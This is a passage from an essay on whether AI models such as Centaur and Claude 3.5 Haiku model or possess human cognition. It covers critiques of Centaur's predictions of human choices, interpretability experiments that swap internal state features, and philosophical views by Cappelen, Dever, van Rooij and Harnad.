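The negative figures mean that the models did worse than guessing. They therefore depended heavily on what the participants had seen and won, which neither a record of key presses nor the layout of the text could replace. Part of the drop in performance may have come from the unfamiliar form of the altered transcripts, since the models had trained only on complete ones. Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This hardly changed the predictions in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects and each trial is independent. Order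 should matter more in a task where each offer of money depends on the participant's last answer, and there shuffling changed the predictions a good deal.

Oh and Gobet did not test Centaur itself, but their models shared its training data and method, and the better ones matched Centaur's scores. Xie and Zhu's result holds for the sequential tasks they examined. Across the wider set of tasks, the models did not rely on that kind of shortcut.

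Centaur's makers had not answered Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's results when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* The makers' later work bears on the charge of overfitting, which is when a model learns quirks of its training data that don't carry over to anything else. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled a larger collection, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants. On new tasks from it, Centaur predicted people better than Llama did by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). The gain is modest, but overfitting alone would not have produced it. Oh and Gobet's smaller models transferred less well. On eighteen new experiments, only three of the fourteen beat the best language model that had not been trained on human choices.

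### Letting the model play

All these scores depend on showing the model what the person actually did on each trial before it predicts the next one. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a player chooses one of two slot machines for 55 plays, notices that the other now pays better, and switches to it for the remaining 45. A model that always gives a 90% probability to the player repeating the last choice will favor the right machine on 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But when the model plays by itself, its choices don't depend on what it wins, so it can't respond to the change in payouts.

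Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play by feeding its own choices back to it. In the game they gave it, one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 plays. Centaur had predicted choices in this game better than Llama, but when it played, its shift to the better machine was weak. In some runs it chose the same machine to the end. Llama, the worse predictor, switched more as a learner should. (The learner here was the Rescorla–Wagner rule, whose simulated choices served as the standard, so this part of the experiment involved no people.)

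Centaur was also tested on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. The participant has to work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur kept using old rules after the rule had changed, and stopped using correct ones, much more often than people do.

Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur by itself, with better results. In a game with two slot machines called the horizon task, it won 54.12 points on average, compared with 52.78 for people, and it explored unfamiliar machines about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues used the same game and found that Centaur did not reproduce its best-known effect, that people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Both results can be true because two players can reach the same average score while timing their exploration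 differently. The game is designed to measure that timing, so the failure matters more than the similar average scores.

Bowers and other psychologists found larger differences. Their commentary, also called *Centaur* (2025), argues that the model lacks the most basic limits of human thinking and so behaves implausibly when researchers make simple changes to an experiment. University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* gives short-term memory and reaction times as examples. People can hold only a handful of unrelated digits in mind, while a language model can access every digit in its text. The evidence on reaction times is mixed. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice was a better predictor of how long people took to make it than the cognitive models' uncertainty was. But Centaur itself does not take longer over hard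 choices.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur doesn't rule out behaviour that a theory of memory would. Better scores would not answer this objection. No serious theory allows memories to become easier to recall the longer they go unused, but if someone invented data from people with such memories and trained Centaur on it, the model would presumably learn to predict those people too. Orr and colleagues therefore regard Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition. They also point out that it has 7,000 parameters for every choice in its data, although its makers adjusted only about ten per choice. They are right that Centaur doesn't explain why people choose as they do. Oh and Gobet agree that this is true of their own models, and recommend using them to estimate how predictable people are, so that psychologists can tell how much their theories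 still leave out.

Binz and colleagues used Centaur in this way. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, listed from most to least reliable, approved of it. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, read the transcripts and suggested that people pick the product with more approvals and consult the best expert only to break a tie. Binz and colleagues turned this into a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. For example, someone might prefer a product that only the best expert liked to one that the second and third liked. So they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. This improved the formula's score from 181.7 to 71.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. The final formula is a candidate explanation because we can use it to work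 out what a person would do if an expert became less reliable. Centaur helped the researchers find it, as a good set of observations might have done.

### Swapping Texas for California

Changing a transcript can show researchers which information a model uses, but to learn what the model does with that information, they have to change something inside the model. In a language model, they can read and overwrite every internal number while it runs, which nobody can do with a living brain.

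In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. Single units in such a model rarely have a recognisable meaning, so the researchers trained a second network to redescribe the model's activity in terms of about 30 million "features", many of which do. One group of features, for example, is active when a text is about Texas.

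Researchers asked a language model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. It could have reached this answer in at least two ways. It might have learned from its training text to associate Dallas with Austin, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Both computations give the same answer, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. But replacing Texas with another state in the model's intermediate computation should change the answer only if the model used the second one.

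Lindsey and colleagues turned down the Texas features and turned up the California features, which they had found with a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered Sacramento, though Dallas was still in the sentence. With features for Georgia it answered Atlanta, and with features for the Byzantine Empire, Constantinople. If the model had only linked Dallas with Austin, replacing the Texas features would not have changed the answer to the matching capital each time. In Geiger and colleagues' terms, the two-step computation is a causal abstraction of this part of the model, at least for these interventions.

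The two-step account is incomplete. The researchers also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the two steps. Some of the swaps needed stronger interventions than others, and the method explained only about a quarter of the sentences they tried to their satisfaction. Sutter and colleagues identified the danger that a flexible enough translation can make a network match any algorithm. That danger is smaller here because the researchers trained the features on the model's activity in general, without the two-step hypothesis in mind, but it remains because people still chose which features to group together as "Texas".

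Another of their experiments shows why this evidence has to come from inside. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method that schools teach, of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had learned from people's writing how people explain addition, and it had learned separately how to add. (People misreport their own reasoning too, so this alone doesn't set the model apart.)

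Similar work on Centaur would show whether it has anything like the value V in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Researchers could look for a state that rises after a win on a machine and falls after a loss, increase it directly, and check whether Centaur then prefers that machine as strongly as the rule predicts. Binz and colleagues list studying Centaur's internal representations as future work. Finding such a state would establish which computation Centaur carries out, but not that people carry out the same one.

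### From predicting people to thinking

Could Centaur's success be evidence that it thinks? The argument would run as follows:

1. Centaur predicts what people choose in a wide range of experiments.
2. It could do this only if it shared the causal structure that produces their choices.
3. That causal structure is enough for cognition, so Centaur has cognition.

Line 1 is mostly true of people in general and less clearly true of individuals. Binz and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models predict a particular person better when given the person's age, nationality, education and similar facts, and found an effect close to zero. A record of what the person has done seems to help more. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) describes a model that predicts someone's choices in one task from the same person's choices in another. The predictions got worse when the researchers substituted a different person's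 choices or left out the other task, so the model was using something about the individual.

The argument fails at line 2. Guest and Martin showed that a match with human data doesn't establish that a model does what people do, and Centaur is an example. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to its makers treating successful imitation as a sign that the model and the human mind work alike. If the two share causal structure, corresponding changes to each must have corresponding effects, whether the changes are to what a participant sees or to what happens inside.

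Centaur's record is mixed when what a participant sees is changed. It coped with the switch to magic carpets and with a third slot machine, but when it played alone, its choices did not follow the rewards as a learner's would. Orr and colleagues also note that many of the original participants saw pictures, often with precise timing, while Centaur read a description, and that nobody has tested whether people given the descriptions behave in the same way.

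There is almost no evidence about the effects of internal changes. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity predicts brain scans better than Llama's does, but this is again only a match, since the scanned brains were undisturbed. A better test could start from patients with frontal lobe damage, who tend to keep following old rules in the card sorting test. Researchers could look for the part of Centaur that tracks the current rule and weaken it. If Centaur's errors then changed in the same pattern, and weakening other parts did not have this effect, line 2 would begin to look plausible.

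Line 3 depends on how much structure Centaur would have to share. If people who play slot machines follow the Rescorla–Wagner rule, then a spreadsheet with two cells, one for each machine's value, shares the causal structure behind their choices at that level of description. It also learns from rewards, if learning means only that a state changes with experience and affects later choices. Few people would say that the spreadsheet has a mind. Chalmers's argument for computational sufficiency doesn't imply that it does, because the argument concerns a system with the whole pattern of causes in a person's brain. A model that shared the structure behind 160 laboratory tasks would have far less than that whole pattern. It might still have the particular abilities that consist in the shared structure, such as learning which machine pays. Whether it felt anything would depend on how the dispute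 between Chalmers and Harnad about feeling is resolved.

So Centaur's match to human choices is good evidence that those choices are predictable, little evidence that Centaur chooses as people do, and no evidence that it has a mind. Someone might still think it has a mind for other reasons.

### "It is only a model"

The opposite argument, that Centaur doesn't think because it is only a model of thinking, fails for the same reason as the claim that Avida's programs don't evolve because biologists use them as a simulation. Whether something is a model depends on how people use it. Before Binz and colleagues adapted it, Llama was a general-purpose language model, and nobody had to regard it as a model of anything. If using Centaur to predict what participants do in experiments showed that it doesn't think, then using a person to make such predictions would show that the person doesn't think.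 But a psychologist might ask a colleague, "What would you do here?" to predict what others will do, and the colleague would still be thinking.

Lerchner's argument is more serious because it concerns computation, whether or not anyone uses the computer as a model. People who say "only a model" may also be making a good point about evidence. When a stranger says she is afraid, the simplest explanation is usually that she is, but when a language model writes the same words, another explanation is that it learned them from the many people who have written such sentences. Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, develops this objection for consciousness. Training on human testimony makes a machine's testimony much weaker evidence for a mind, and Centaur's training on human choices does the same for its human-like choices, though neither kind of training is evidence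 that the machine has no mind.

A machine might also think while resembling people poorly. Aircraft fly without flapping their wings, and an engineer would not test whether a machine could fly by asking how well it predicted a sparrow's movements. The results of Binz and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model can be good at reasoning without being a good model of human reasoning. They compared language models trained only to predict text with versions that companies had trained further to act as assistants or to solve problems step by step. The further training made the models worse at predicting people, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations for assistants and 0.14 for models trained to reason. The gap in experiments on reasoning was among the largest. Binz and colleagues suggest that people rely on rules of thumb and make characteristic mistakes, which a model learns from text and then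 loses when its makers reward correct answers.

In one case from mathematics, resemblance to people is irrelevant. Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI released a proof that month of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been open since 2002. One of the company's AI systems found the proof. The conjecture concerns problems whose best solution is hard to find, such as dividing a group into two teams so that as many pairs of enemies as possible are on opposite teams. A known method always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best division would. The conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more, unless a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard is easy after all. OpenAI also released a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks every step automatically. According to Aaronson, the complexity theorist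 Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

Lean would accept the same proof from a student, a committee or a machine. We can know that the system can prove hard theorems without comparing its internal steps or its mistakes with a mathematician's. When Appel and Haken used a computer for the four-colour theorem, it checked cases within a plan that people had made, whereas OpenAI's system came up with the new construction itself. If finding a proof is a cognitive ability, as it surely is in people, the system has that ability. To learn whether it finds proofs the way humans do, we would need the kind of evidence that Lindsey and colleagues collected about Texas, and similar evidence about mathematicians. The proof doesn't settle whether the system understood the theorem, if understanding includes knowing what it was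 like to see why the theorem was true.

### Three views of present systems

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the boldest view, that language models like ChatGPT understand, know, believe, want and intend. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, rather than from the details of how a model works. They argue that answering a question normally requires knowing something, that knowing requires believing, and that acting requires intending. From a few links of this kind they arrive at a whole set of mental states. They criticise the objection that a model "is just predicting the next word" because a low-level description doesn't exclude a higher-level one, just as describing a brain as neurons firing doesn't exclude that a person is thinking. They deliberately leave consciousness out.

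The first observation is the weak point. If "answers a question" means only producing the right words, a giant table of stored replies answers questions without knowing anything. If it means more, someone has to show that the model does more. Cappelen and Dever reasonably treat the observations as evidence rather than proof, and for some cases there is now better evidence from inside the model. When a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas answers "Austin" by using an internal representation of Texas, and answers "Sacramento" when that representation is changed, it has something that functions much like a belief about where Dallas is. Their approach is less convincing for desires and intentions, because it is harder to say which changes inside a model would count as changes in what it wants.

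They also answer those who list things that language models supposedly lack, such as a body or contact with the world. For each one, they argue that either models have it or people can think without it. For example, a person blind from birth can know a great deal about colours.

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, but deny that anyone can feasibly produce it by training a machine on examples of human behaviour. To prove this, they consider a task that is easier than the real one. An engineer may draw as many examples as needed of how people behave in various situations, and has to find a program of limited size that does slightly better than chance at behaving as people might. They show that a method that could always do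 this in a reasonable time could also solve problems that computer scientists consider intractable. They conclude that present systems are at best "decoys", which look like minds and mislead people about how their own minds work.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how the examples are distributed. A method has to succeed for every pattern of behaviour that the proof allows, including patterns far stranger than anything people do. Human behaviour may be much easier to learn than the worst case, especially for a method that happens to suit it. Centaur's training found a program that predicts people better than chance, though only in laboratory tasks, and the theorem does not rule that out. The theorem also measures success by how closely a machine matches human behaviour, so it does not apply to machines that think in some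 other way. The warning about decoys, which is much the same as Guest and Martin's point, is still worth heeding because it doesn't depend on the proof.

Harnad's view lies between these two and is in some ways the most demanding. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), written partly as a dialogue with ChatGPT, he denies that the program understands but admits that nobody knows how it does so much without understanding. His explanation starts from dictionaries. A person who knew no Chinese could look up a Chinese word in a Chinese dictionary, then look up the words in its definition, and go on for ever without learning what any of them meant. Harnad and his colleagues had calculated that someone who already knew the meanings of about 1% of the words in a dictionary could use them to define all the rest. People learn at least some words by seeing, handling and sorting the things the words refer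 to. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can then learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise the first one she sees.

A language model trained only on text has all the definitions but no direct contact with the things they define. Harnad suggests that such a model does so well because people who had that contact wrote the text, and their words reflect it, so at a huge scale the structure of language partly mirrors the structure of the world. The Texas features fit this suggestion. They are correctly related to Dallas and Austin because the people who wrote the training text knew where those cities were.

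Cappelen and Dever would ask why second-hand contact isn't enough, since most people know Texas only from words and pictures. Harnad answers that these people learned other words directly and can build up the rest from them. A model trained on text differs in this respect, but engineers can reduce the difference by training models on images and sound, and by connecting them to robots that have to pick things up. If such a robot learned to sort horses from zebras by looking at them, it would meet Harnad's demand for grounding. He would still not say that it understood unless understanding felt like something to it, a condition Cappelen and Dever set aside from the start. Their disagreement about present systems is therefore partly about what a machine trained on text can do, much of which experiments can settle, and partly about whether a word like "understand" includes feeling.
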